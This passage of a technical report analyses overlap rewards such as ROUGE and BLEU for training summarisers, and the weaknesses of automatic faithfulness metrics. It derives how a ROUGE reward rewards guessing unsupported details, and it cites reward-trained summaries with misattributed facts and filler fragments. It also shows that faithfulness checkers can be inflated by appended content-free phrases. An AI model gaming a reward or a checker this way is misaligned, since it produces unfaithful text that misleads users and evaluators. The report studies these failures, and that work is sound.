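ROUGE counts matching words, so it provides no gradient for updating a model's parameters. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser on CNN/DailyMail with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each document, the model writes one summary by sampling each word from its own probabilities, and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training makes the first summary more likely if it has a higher ROUGE-L score than the second, and less likely if it has a lower one. Zhang and colleagues later used the same method on X-ray reports.

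All the words in a summary share one reward, so if a summary beats the baseline because it names the right city, training also makes a false date in the same summary more likely. Over thousands of documents, these accidental effects largely cancel out, and the model learns to produce whatever raises the score on average.

### When guessing pays

Guessing can raise the average score. The rule below is this report's own derivation, not a published result.

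Suppose a summary has c words, its reference has r words, and m words match, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 2m ÷ (c + r). The model could add one more word. Let p be the probability that this word matches a word in the reference that the summary has not already matched. The expected score with the extra word is:

2(m + p) ÷ (c + r + 1)

Adding the word pays if this is greater than 2m ÷ (c + r). Multiplying out gives (m + p)(c + r) > m(c + r + 1), and subtracting m(c + r) from both sides leaves p(c + r) > m. The condition is therefore:

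p > m ÷ (c + r) = F1 ÷ 2

The best system in Maynez and colleagues' study of XSum had an average ROUGE-1 score of 38.4 out of 100. At that score, adding a word to a summary raises the expected score if the word has more than a 19.2% chance of matching the reference, so a guess that is wrong four times in five still raises the score slightly on average.

A 20-word summary that shares 8 words with a 22-word reference has a ROUGE-1 score of 16/42, or 38.1%. Adding another word that matches the reference raises the score to 18/43, or 41.9%, while adding one that doesn't match lowers it to 16/43, or 37.2%. A match therefore raises the score about four times as much as a miss lowers it. A miss only means that the word is absent from the reference, so a true detail that the reference leaves out lowers the score as much as an invented one.

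The threshold is lower for weaker summarisers. The copying model in the same study averaged 30.0, so its threshold is 15%. For a phrase, the threshold applies to the average chance of a match per word. If "in" has a 50% chance of matching and the year after it has no chance, the average for "in 2016" is 25%. At a score of 38, adding the phrase raises the expected score even though the year is certain to be wrong.

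ROUGE-L follows the same rule, except that p is the chance that the new word lengthens the longest common subsequence. For ROUGE-2, p is the chance that a new word pair matches, and the threshold is half the ROUGE-2 score, which is much lower. Paulus and colleagues' model scored 14.8 on ROUGE-2 before reinforcement learning, so adding a word pair at the end would raise the expected score if the pair had more than a 7.4% chance of matching. This may explain why, when they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

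Ordinary training on references encourages this less. A model trained to predict the next word does best when it assigns a probability of 20% to a word that follows 20% of the time. With a ROUGE reward alone, the best policy is to include every word above the threshold every time. Developers often combine the reward with some ordinary training, which limits how much the model changes.

### References that contain unsupported details

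Whether the added words are faithful depends partly on the references. For a detail that is missing from the article, p is the chance that the reference includes it anyway. If references contained only what their articles supported, p would be close to zero apart from accidental matches, and inventing a detail would usually lower the score. But in the XSum sample that Maynez and colleagues checked, 76.9% of references contained something the article did not support.

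For example, the faithful summary of the Goldsmith article scored 66.7, because nine of its 11 words match the 16-word reference. Adding "2016", which is in the reference but not in the article, would raise the score to 20/28, or 71.4. Any other year would lower it to 64.3. Because the score is already high, guessing a year would raise the expected score only if the guess had more than a one-in-three chance of matching the reference.

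*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) gives another example from XSum. The article calls a cyclist "Archibald" and "the Scottish cyclist". The reference adds that her first name is Katie and that her victory was at the European track championships in Paris, none of which is in the article. A model might have learned her first name in earlier training, but it can only produce the right city by chance.

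The 76.9% figure is not a value of p. A model may learn that BBC introductions usually give a first name without learning to predict the right one. Maynez and colleagues trained their systems to predict the references, without a ROUGE reward, so the systems' hallucinations are not evidence about reinforcement learning. These hallucinations do suggest that references with unsupported details can cause errors even without a reward that encourages guessing.

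An obvious remedy is to remove the faulty references. Guo and colleagues scored every article and reference in XSum with three automatic measures of faithfulness:

- BERTScore precision, calculated against the article.
- BARTScore, which is based on how probable a language model finds the summary when given the article.
- DAE, which judges whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary.

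They dropped any pair in the bottom quarter on at least one measure, which left 118,427 of the 204,045 training pairs, or 58%. They then trained the same summariser on the full set, the filtered set and a random 58% of the pairs.

| Score of the trained summariser on XSum | Random 58% | Full set | Filtered 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision against the article | 0.8973 | 0.8944 | 0.8982 |
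| BARTScore | −2.386 | −2.452 | −2.383 |
| DAE | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.447 |
| ROUGE-2 against filtered references | 20.27 | 21.78 | 21.50 |

Filtering improved all three faithfulness scores and lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.28 points. But training on the random subset, which should contain about the same proportion of faulty references as the full set, improved BERTScore and BARTScore almost as much. Guo and colleagues take this as further evidence that too much erroneous data does harm. A simpler explanation is that training on fewer examples changed the model in some other way, perhaps by making it copy more. Only DAE improved clearly more with filtering than with random selection. DAE was also one of the filters, so the summariser may partly have learned to produce summaries that score well on it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation.

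They also describe earlier attempts to clean the data. GEM, a collection of text-generation tests, filtered XSum with a classifier trained on Maynez and colleagues' annotations, but did not compare models trained on the original and filtered versions. Goyal and Durrett kept all the references but ignored the unsupported words in them during training. Guo and colleagues prefer to drop whole examples, because language models learn each word in the context of the others.

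All of this work studies models trained to predict references. It supports the idea that faulty references encourage hallucination, but it doesn't show how cleaner references would affect a model trained on a ROUGE reward.

### News summarisers trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues compared ordinary training, training on the ROUGE-L reward alone, and a mixture of the two. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

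| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the ROUGE-L reward alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the lowest human ratings. The model trained on the mixture had a smaller gain in ROUGE and the highest human ratings. Nobody rated faithfulness, so the experiment shows that a higher ROUGE score can come with worse writing, but it doesn't show whether it comes with more factual errors.

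The paper prints one example with a clear factual error. The article reports that the racing driver Jenson Button failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, and that Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The model trained only on ROUGE-L wrote that "Button has out-qualified" and then "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain". Eight of these ten words also occur in the reference's sentence about Hamilton, but the summary attributes Hamilton's results to Button, who didn't start the race. The summary ends in fragments such as "In" and "And", common words that have a fair chance of matching something in a long reference.

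This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0. The summaries from ordinary and mixed training score 41.6 and 44.0, and also contain false statements about Button. One example can't show which kind of training produces more errors, but here the summary with the highest reward would have been one with a serious error.

Later work on ROUGE rewards also left faithfulness unmeasured. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), a ROUGE-L reward improved every automatic score on CNN/DailyMail. The human evaluation covered 100 samples from a different model, whose reward also measured important content and entailment. People preferred that model to See and colleagues' summariser on relevance and readability. Maynez and colleagues criticised this line of research for not checking whether the rewards made summaries more faithful.

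*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared ROUGE with reward models trained on people's choices between summaries. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score, rather than training a model on ROUGE. Selecting by ROUGE gave worse summaries than selecting by the reward models, and quality declined sooner as the number of candidates grew. The paper also describes an earlier study by Böhm and colleagues, who trained one summariser on ROUGE and another on a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 CNN/DailyMail summaries. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on the learned reward. Both comparisons are evidence that ROUGE is a poor target for overall quality, but neither shows how much of the difference came from factual errors.

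### X-ray reports, where a ROUGE reward helped

Zhang and colleagues found that training with a ROUGE reward made summaries of X-ray reports more accurate by their measure. They took a summariser already trained to predict radiologists' summaries and trained it further with one of three rewards: ROUGE-L, a correctness reward, or a combination of the two. A program called CheXpert checks each summary for conditions such as pneumonia or a pneumothorax, and the correctness reward is the share of conditions on which the generated summary and the reference agree. All three versions were still trained partly to predict radiologists' summaries, because Paulus and colleagues had found that training on a reward alone made summaries less readable.

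The researchers tested the models on 18,827 reports from Stanford and 29,494 from Rhode Island Hospital. For factual F1, they compared CheXpert's records for the generated summaries with those for the references, calculated an F1 score for each condition and averaged the scores.

| | Stanford ROUGE-1 | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-1 | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.3 | 55.9 | 54.1 | 69.3 |
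| ROUGE-L reward | 52.0 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 73.3 |
| Correctness reward | 50.7 | 65.9 | 55.2 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 52.0 | 64.5 | 57.0 | 74.8 |

At Stanford, training with the ROUGE-L reward alone gained 7.3 points, compared with 10 for the correctness reward. The result was similar at the second hospital, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one dataset. Zhang and colleagues called the result surprising, given how poorly ROUGE detects errors in single summaries.

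One reason for the improvement may be that the original model often said too little. In 34% of its Stanford summaries, it wrote "no significant interval change", a stock phrase meaning that nothing important has changed since the last scan. Radiologists used the phrase in 17% of theirs, and the model trained with both rewards used it in 24%. For one patient with worsening pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), the original model used this phrase, while the model trained with both rewards reported the oedema, the pleural effusions and the other main findings.

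The guessing rule can help explain this. At a ROUGE-1 score of 48, adding words raises the score if their average chance of matching is above 24%. In an X-ray summary, the obvious words to add are the conditions listed in the radiologist's findings. If the model copies one correctly, the addition is faithful even when the radiologist left it out of the summary. So the incentive that encourages an XSum model to guess a city can also encourage a radiology model to report a real finding.

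Factual F1 may overstate how much false statements fell. It penalises leaving out a condition as well as reporting one wrongly, and the published scores don't separate the two. It also compares the summary with the reference rather than the findings, because CheXpert was less accurate on the findings. This gives an advantage to a model trained to resemble the reference.

Human ratings are somewhat reassuring about the model trained on both rewards. Two radiologists compared its summaries with the original model's for 50 reports. For correctness and completeness, they preferred the new summaries 31% of the time and the old ones 14%, with ties in the rest. For fluency, they preferred the old summaries 33% of the time and the new ones 7%. The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had no human evaluation.

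### Do faithful references explain the difference?

The radiology result suggests that an overlap reward is safer when the references are faithful. Radiologists write their summaries from their own findings, so most of what a reference contains should be in the source. XSum's references often add facts that are not in the source. Under the guessing rule, a ROUGE reward should therefore work better on radiology reports than on XSum.

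However, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how faithful the radiologists' summaries were. The two radiologists who compared human summaries with those of the model trained on both rewards judged the model's more correct and complete 23% of the time and the human ones 28%. Some of the references may therefore have had faults.

*What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (Adams, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests this explanation more directly, and part of the results go against it. The researchers used calibration, in which the model does not write new summaries during training, unlike in reinforcement learning. Two summarisers each generated ten candidate summaries of every document, and the researchers ranked the candidates by a combination of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore against the reference. They then trained a model to give higher-ranked candidates a higher probability,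 using four candidates per document and keeping some ordinary training.

They did this for hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. The hospital references had the most unsupported content. The next table shows average results over 14 ways of choosing the four candidates. Each result is the change from the model's score before calibration, measured in standard deviations. The faithfulness measure combines three automatic scores that compare the summary with the source.

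| Change after calibration to overlap and BERTScore | Hospital records | Chemistry | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | +0.211 | +0.044 | +0.027 |
| Automatic faithfulness | +0.104 | −0.040 | +0.001 |

Faithfulness improved most on examples with the worst references. Adams and colleagues suggest that training on the model's own summaries, many of which copy heavily from the source, reduces the influence of poor references. Calibration also gives a model less opportunity to find guesses that raise its score, because it only ranks existing summaries, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards higher-scoring additions.

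Copying alone doesn't explain the pattern. Calibration raised a standard measure of the length of copied passages on all three kinds of document. The measure rose from 9.2 to 11.4 for chemistry, where faithfulness fell, but only from 3.1 to 3.5 for the hospital records, where faithfulness rose. Hospital summaries also started with much lower faithfulness scores, which left more room to improve.

Adams and colleagues then asked trained chemists to mark the errors in 75 abstracts that three models had generated for the same 25 papers. The chemists also ranked each paper's three abstracts by relevance, with 1 as the best.

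| Average per abstract | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | All errors | Relevance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| Calibrated to overlap and BERTScore | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Calibrated for faithfulness | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Over 25 abstracts, the model calibrated to overlap and BERTScore made about five more extrinsic errors (unsupported material) and eight fewer intrinsic ones (misrepresentations of the paper), so its total number of errors fell slightly. These numbers are too small to be sure of either change. The researchers suggest that the extra unsupported material could come from imitating real abstracts, which may bring in outside knowledge. The guessing rule also predicts this kind of error.

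Automatically measured faithfulness also rose more when the researchers calibrated on shorter candidates. The average gain over the three kinds of document was 0.106 with the four shortest candidates, compared with 0.009 with the four longest. They warn that such comparisons show trends and not causes, because candidate sets differ in several ways at once.

Faithful references are therefore at most part of the explanation. They remove much of the reward for inventing details, but ROUGE still deducts very little for a false "no" or for crediting Button with Hamilton's results. The outcome also seems to depend on which errors the model made before it was trained on the reward. A model that leaves out important findings can improve by adding words, but one that already adds too much may get worse. None of these studies ran the better test, which would be to train the same summariser with the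 same overlap reward on filtered and unfiltered references, then have people check its summaries against the sources.

### BLEU rewards for language models

Recent work on large language models has used overlap rewards again, mostly outside summarisation. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions. They first tested how often BLEU agreed with human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU gave the preferred answer a higher score 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched human preferences 65.1% of the time, and two reward models trained on human preferences reached about 77%.

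The researchers then trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 instructions where the untrained model had scored poorly. For each instruction, the model wrote eight answers, and training favoured those with a BLEU score above the group's average. The instructions came from a collection in which people wrote about 45% of the references and language models wrote the rest.

Training with the BLEU reward raised the largest Qwen model's average score on four instruction-following tests from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a reward model raised it to 45.9, and ordinary training on the references raised it to 40.0. Random rewards gave 35.3, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement. Two co-authors also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model versions without knowing which model had written each one. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer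 to be at least as good in 67.5% of comparisons, and the other in 52.5%.

Chang and colleagues also measured this Qwen model's factuality using VeriScore, an automatic score for the claims in long answers. The BLEU-trained model did better than the other two versions on two sets of questions and about as well as the reward-model version on a third, so an overlap reward does not necessarily make a model less accurate. But VeriScore measures whether claims are true of the world, and the questions came without source documents. A summariser could do well on such a test while adding true facts that its source doesn't contain.

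BLEU matched people's choices between answers more often when its references were of higher quality. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it agreed with people more than 72% of the time. With a reference from a model of only half a billion parameters, agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than for always choosing the longer answer. The evidence from training is weaker. Chang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on references from five language models. They found a correlation of 0.34 between BLEU's agreement with people when using a model's references and the performance of the model trained on them. They call this moderately strong, but five models are too few to establish much.

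A BLEU reward doesn't need a reference. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained models that answer questions using documents found by a search. The researchers wrote each question in several ways and rewarded each answer for its BLEU similarity to the model's answers to the other versions. Answers became more consistent, and the paper reports that accuracy stayed the same or improved. However, the reward also included a comparison with the correct answer when answers were short. It had no such comparison for longer answers, so a false statement repeated in every answer would receive the same reward as a true one. The paper notes that a model can be consistent by repeating the same wrong answer.

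### BERTScore as a training signal

BERTScore has had mixed results as a training signal. Zhang and colleagues tried it on X-ray reports and found it worked poorly, probably because the underlying models had learned mostly from news and web pages. Chang and colleagues found it could match BLEU as a reward for following instructions. In the study of consistent answers, it gave similar results to BLEU but required much more computation.

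In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested BERTScore outside summarisation, on the task of recovering a text from a language model's internal representation of it. One model read a short passage, and a second model tried to reconstruct it from a single vector taken from inside the first. As in summarisation, the output could leave out details or invent them.

For each passage, the second model wrote eight reconstructions. The researchers paired a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one and trained the model to prefer the first, a method called direct preference optimisation. They compared three ways of scoring the reconstructions. One was BERTScore against the original passage. For the other two, a language model answered a question about either the gist of the passage or a specific detail, using only the reconstruction, and then graded the answer against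 the original.

| Score used in training | BERTScore | Gist preserved | Detail preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist question | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail question | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore had no clear effect on how much gist and detail were preserved across 1,560 test passages. Preserved gist and detail fell by 0.007 and 0.003, but these losses are too small to count as real harm. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their main experiment, which used a different reward, with five random seeds, the improvement from training had a standard deviation of about 0.01.

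In the other two rows, training on the questions produced reconstructions that preserved much more of the content, even though BERTScore fell by 0.06 to 0.08. The comparison favours the question-based rewards because the same language model graded answers in both training and testing, but that advantage can't explain why training on BERTScore failed to raise BERTScore.

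## How dedicated faithfulness metrics check a summary, and what they miss

Faithfulness metrics score how well the source document supports the summary. They don't need a reference summary, so a faithful summary doesn't lose points for being worded differently from one. Developers have built them from entailment models, question-answering systems and, more recently, large language models.

### Entailment models

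An entailment model checks a summary by judging whether the source implies it, as in Maynez and colleagues' study. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), Falke and colleagues first tried this in 2019 and found that standard entailment data prepared models poorly for the task. Such data mostly pairs one sentence with another, whereas a news article has dozens of sentences.

FactCC's developers trained it on artificial errors instead. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) sets out how they made the training data:

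1. Pick a random sentence from a source document and label it consistent with that document.
2. Reword the sentence without changing its meaning, for example by translating it into another language and back, and label the result consistent too.
3. Change the meaning of these sentences, by negating them or swapping a name, number or pronoun, and label the results inconsistent.

They then trained BERT to predict the label from the document and the sentence. The finished model takes a document and one summary sentence and outputs "consistent" or "inconsistent".

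The swapped numbers come from elsewhere in the same document, so the training data should contain many errors like "2014" for "2019" in the Ebola sentence. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports a weighted accuracy of 72.88% for FactCC, about 20% higher than an ordinary entailment model's, but notes that FactCC misclassifies highly abstractive summaries. This is unsurprising, because every correct example in its training data is a source sentence or a light rewording of one. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) adds that fixed rules can hardly simulate every type of error.

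SummaC (2022) uses ordinary entailment models but compares only one sentence with one sentence. It fills a matrix with the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence. Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026), in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, give the formula for the simplest version:

SummaC = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ E(dⱼ, sᵢ)

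Here m is the number of summary sentences, and E(dⱼ, sᵢ) is the probability that source sentence dⱼ entails summary sentence sᵢ. A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses a small trained layer to combine these probabilities.

Suppose the entailment model gives supported sentences 0.95 and the Ebola sentence with the wrong year 0.03. The source mentions 2014 only as the year of the outbreak. No source sentence entails an approval in 2014, so the highest entry is 0.03, even though the false sentence had perfect word overlap with the source. The faithful paraphrase, "US regulators cleared the initial Ebola vaccine in 2019", gets about 0.95 if the model recognises the FDA as a US regulator.

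Averaging can still hide the error. If the false sentence is one of five and the source supports the other four, the summary scores (4 × 0.95 + 0.03) ÷ 5, or 0.77. SummaC also has trouble when the evidence is spread across several source sentences. If one sentence dated the outbreak and another dated the approval, neither alone would entail "the vaccine came five years after the outbreak".

Later models process more of the source at once. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignScore and MiniCheck. AlignScore was trained on several related tasks and compares text with chunks of the source. MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write the artificial errors. A MiniCheck version with 7 billion parameters accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for most documents.

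Smaller models can fail because the text is too long. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, used HHEM, Vectara's entailment model, which accepts up to 512 tokens. By default, the software cuts any excess from the end of the input, where the summary is, so the model may score only part of the summary. Jing and colleagues instead moved a window along the source and kept the highest score.

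### Question-answering metrics

FEQA hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, generates a question that the phrase answers, and then looks for the answer in the source. Wang and colleagues' QAGS answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Both metrics score a summary by the average word overlap between the two answers to each question.

The false Ebola sentence, "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014", gives three questions:

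- When did the FDA approve the first vaccine for Ebola? The summary's answer is 2014 and the source's is 2019, so agreement is 0.
- Who approved the first vaccine for Ebola in 2014? If the answering model overlooks the false year, both answers are "the FDA" and agreement is 1.
- What did the FDA approve in 2014? On the same assumption, agreement is again 1.

The average is 0.67, compared with 1.0 for the correct sentence. The metric locates the error because it asks about the year directly.

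The faithful paraphrase, however, may score lower. Its answer to "who" is "US regulators", which shares no word with "the FDA" and so scores 0. "The initial Ebola vaccine" and "the first vaccine for Ebola" have an F1 of 0.67, and the years match, so the average is (0 + 0.67 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.56. Counting shared words in the answers has the same main weakness as ROUGE. QAFactEval, from 2022, instead uses a trained model to compare the answers, which should reduce this problem.

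Questions about nouns are also poor at detecting wrong verbs. If the summary claims that the FDA rejected the vaccine, the metric generates the question "Who rejected the vaccine?", and an answering model that overlooks the verb returns "the FDA". *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested QuestEval, a metric of the same type, on summaries that people had corrected. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after the corrections.

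### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can check a summary without special training. Many methods do this in three steps:

1. One prompt asks a model to split the summary into short claims.
2. A second prompt gives the model the source and asks whether it supports each claim.
3. The program reports the share of supported claims, or fails the summary if any claim is unsupported.

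A metric might split the false Ebola sentence into the claims "the FDA approved a vaccine for Ebola", "it was the first such vaccine" and "the approval was in 2014". The source supports the first two claims and contradicts the third. The score is therefore 2/3, or a fail under the strict rule, and the output shows which claim is wrong.

Under the strict rule, if a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully faithful summary with ten claims passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. These accumulated errors may explain why splitting a summary into claims doesn't always help. When Tamber and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets, splitting raised the average accuracy of the larger AlignScore model from 58.3% to 65.2%, but GPT-4o scored 73.0% with split claims and 77.4% with its best whole-summary prompt. The GPT-4o prompts also differed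 in other ways, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

Smaller models make cruder mistakes as judges. Jing and colleagues had several models rate the faithfulness of travel summaries from 1 to 5, after planting errors such as a wrong price in some of them. GPT-4 did best overall. Llama 3.1 8B was too strict, marking down "all-inclusive atmosphere" because the source had "all inclusive". Claude 3 Haiku was too lenient, giving top marks both to a sentence saying that a traveller's reservation had not changed and to an altered version saying that it had changed several times.

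### Accuracy on current benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for these metrics, combines 11 human-labelled datasets. Its test set has 29,320 claims, each with a source text. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the standings on 15 November 2026 in *GauntletScore*, alongside their own system, which their company sells. GauntletScore puts questions about each part of a claim to up to three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. The other systems in the table are "decision models", which output a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

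| Balanced accuracy (%) | All 11 datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 77.9 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 77.6 |

The ranking means little because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5 to 80.5. Progress has also been slow. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports scores of 77.4 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, from 2024, and 75.9 for GPT-4o. Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed frontier model on its own on about a tenth of the test set, and it scored 79.6.

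Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many unsupported summaries a metric passes. The CNN/DailyMail part of the test has 501 supported summaries and 57 unsupported ones. One decision model used alone caught only 21 of the 57. GauntletScore caught 33, but also wrongly rejected about 25 supported summaries. So a little over half of the summaries it rejected were unsupported. About 5% of the summaries it passed were unsupported, compared with 10% before any checking. These proportions are rough because the test has so few unsupported summaries.

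Simple rules don't solve the problem of wrong dates and figures. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the cases it decided, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

False alarms matter most when people use a metric to estimate how often a model hallucinates. If h is the true share of unsupported claims, c the share of those that the metric catches and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then:

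measured rate = h × c + (1 − h) × f

Averaged over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore catches 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 18.1% of supported ones. At that false-alarm rate, a model that never hallucinated would appear to hallucinate in about 18% of its claims. In October 2026, Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, which uses a version of HHEM, listed rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies. HHEM's false-alarm rate on Vectara's articles may be much lower than GauntletScore's on this benchmark, but differences of a few points between models still need to be read cautiously.

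The gap between types of checker is much wider on VeriGray, a benchmark that contains only summaries. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences written by GPT-5 and other language models. The table leaves out sentences that the annotators could not clearly classify.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated sentences caught | Warnings that were right |
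|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

The test gives GPT-5 some advantages. Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 and four other models to flag possible labelling errors for the annotators to review, and GPT-5's prompt contained the benchmark's definitions, which MiniCheck did not receive. Even so, the gap of more than 20 points suggests that a small checker can do well on LLM-AggreFact and still miss most of the errors in newer summaries.

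VeriGray took its documents from *FaithBench* (2024), on which detectors reached only about 50% accuracy. That figure doesn't describe ordinary summaries, because *FaithBench* selected articles on which detectors disagreed.

### Older benchmarks

Small entailment models looked better on earlier benchmarks. Jing and colleagues report that entailment classifiers were among the best methods for summaries, dialogue and paraphrases on TRUE, a benchmark from 2022. AggreFact, from 2023, collected labelled summaries by systems that predate ChatGPT. Tamber and colleagues ran the same checkers on part of AggreFact and on two sets of summaries by large language models, giving each checker the whole summary at once.

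| Balanced accuracy (%) | AggreFact | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| HHEM 1.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 50.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 63.3 |

FaithBench selected hard articles, which exaggerates the fall in the last column, but AlignScore and HHEM were already close to guessing on RAGTruth. Splitting the RAGTruth summaries into claims raised AlignScore to 67.9% and HHEM to 66.2%, so some of their errors came from judging several sentences together. Results from TRUE and AggreFact are therefore a poor guide to how these metrics perform on summaries by current models.

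### Surface cues

A metric can agree with human labels without checking any facts if unsupported summaries also differ from supported ones in surface features, such as word overlap with the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested for this by training a small neural network to predict the labels from such features alone. They called a summary easy if the network confidently predicted the correct label and hard if it confidently predicted the wrong one. All six metrics they studied performed worse on the hard summaries, with sharp drops for QuestEval and SummaC.

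Some of that fall would occur even with a perfect metric, because summaries with the wrong human label are likely to end up in the hard group. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Ramprasad and Wallace added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. This raised the scores of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a fourth trained metric, UniEval, by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they appended the sentence "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

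The sixth metric, a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, hardly reacted to the added phrases and reliably gave corrected summaries higher scores. However, it sometimes relied on the model's own knowledge instead of the article. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements. They paired each article with a faithful summary that repeated the false statement and an unfaithful one that gave the truth. The metric scored the unfaithful summary higher 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The effect is small, but it matters for fiction, disputed claims and facts that have changed since the model was trained.

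### Long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to keep them faithful, then measured how much the scores from six metrics changed. The source documents were science fiction stories, computer science papers and legal judgments, averaging 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. Most of the metrics can't process that much text at once, so for each summary sentence the researchers retrieved the most similar source sentences with their neighbours, scored the summary sentence against each passage and kept the highest score.

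The table gives average scores for summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights.

| | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

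Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, although it should not have lowered either. Copying an unrelated sentence from the source into the summary raised both scores. MiniCheck's score changed much less, except on the negated versions, where it fell sharply.

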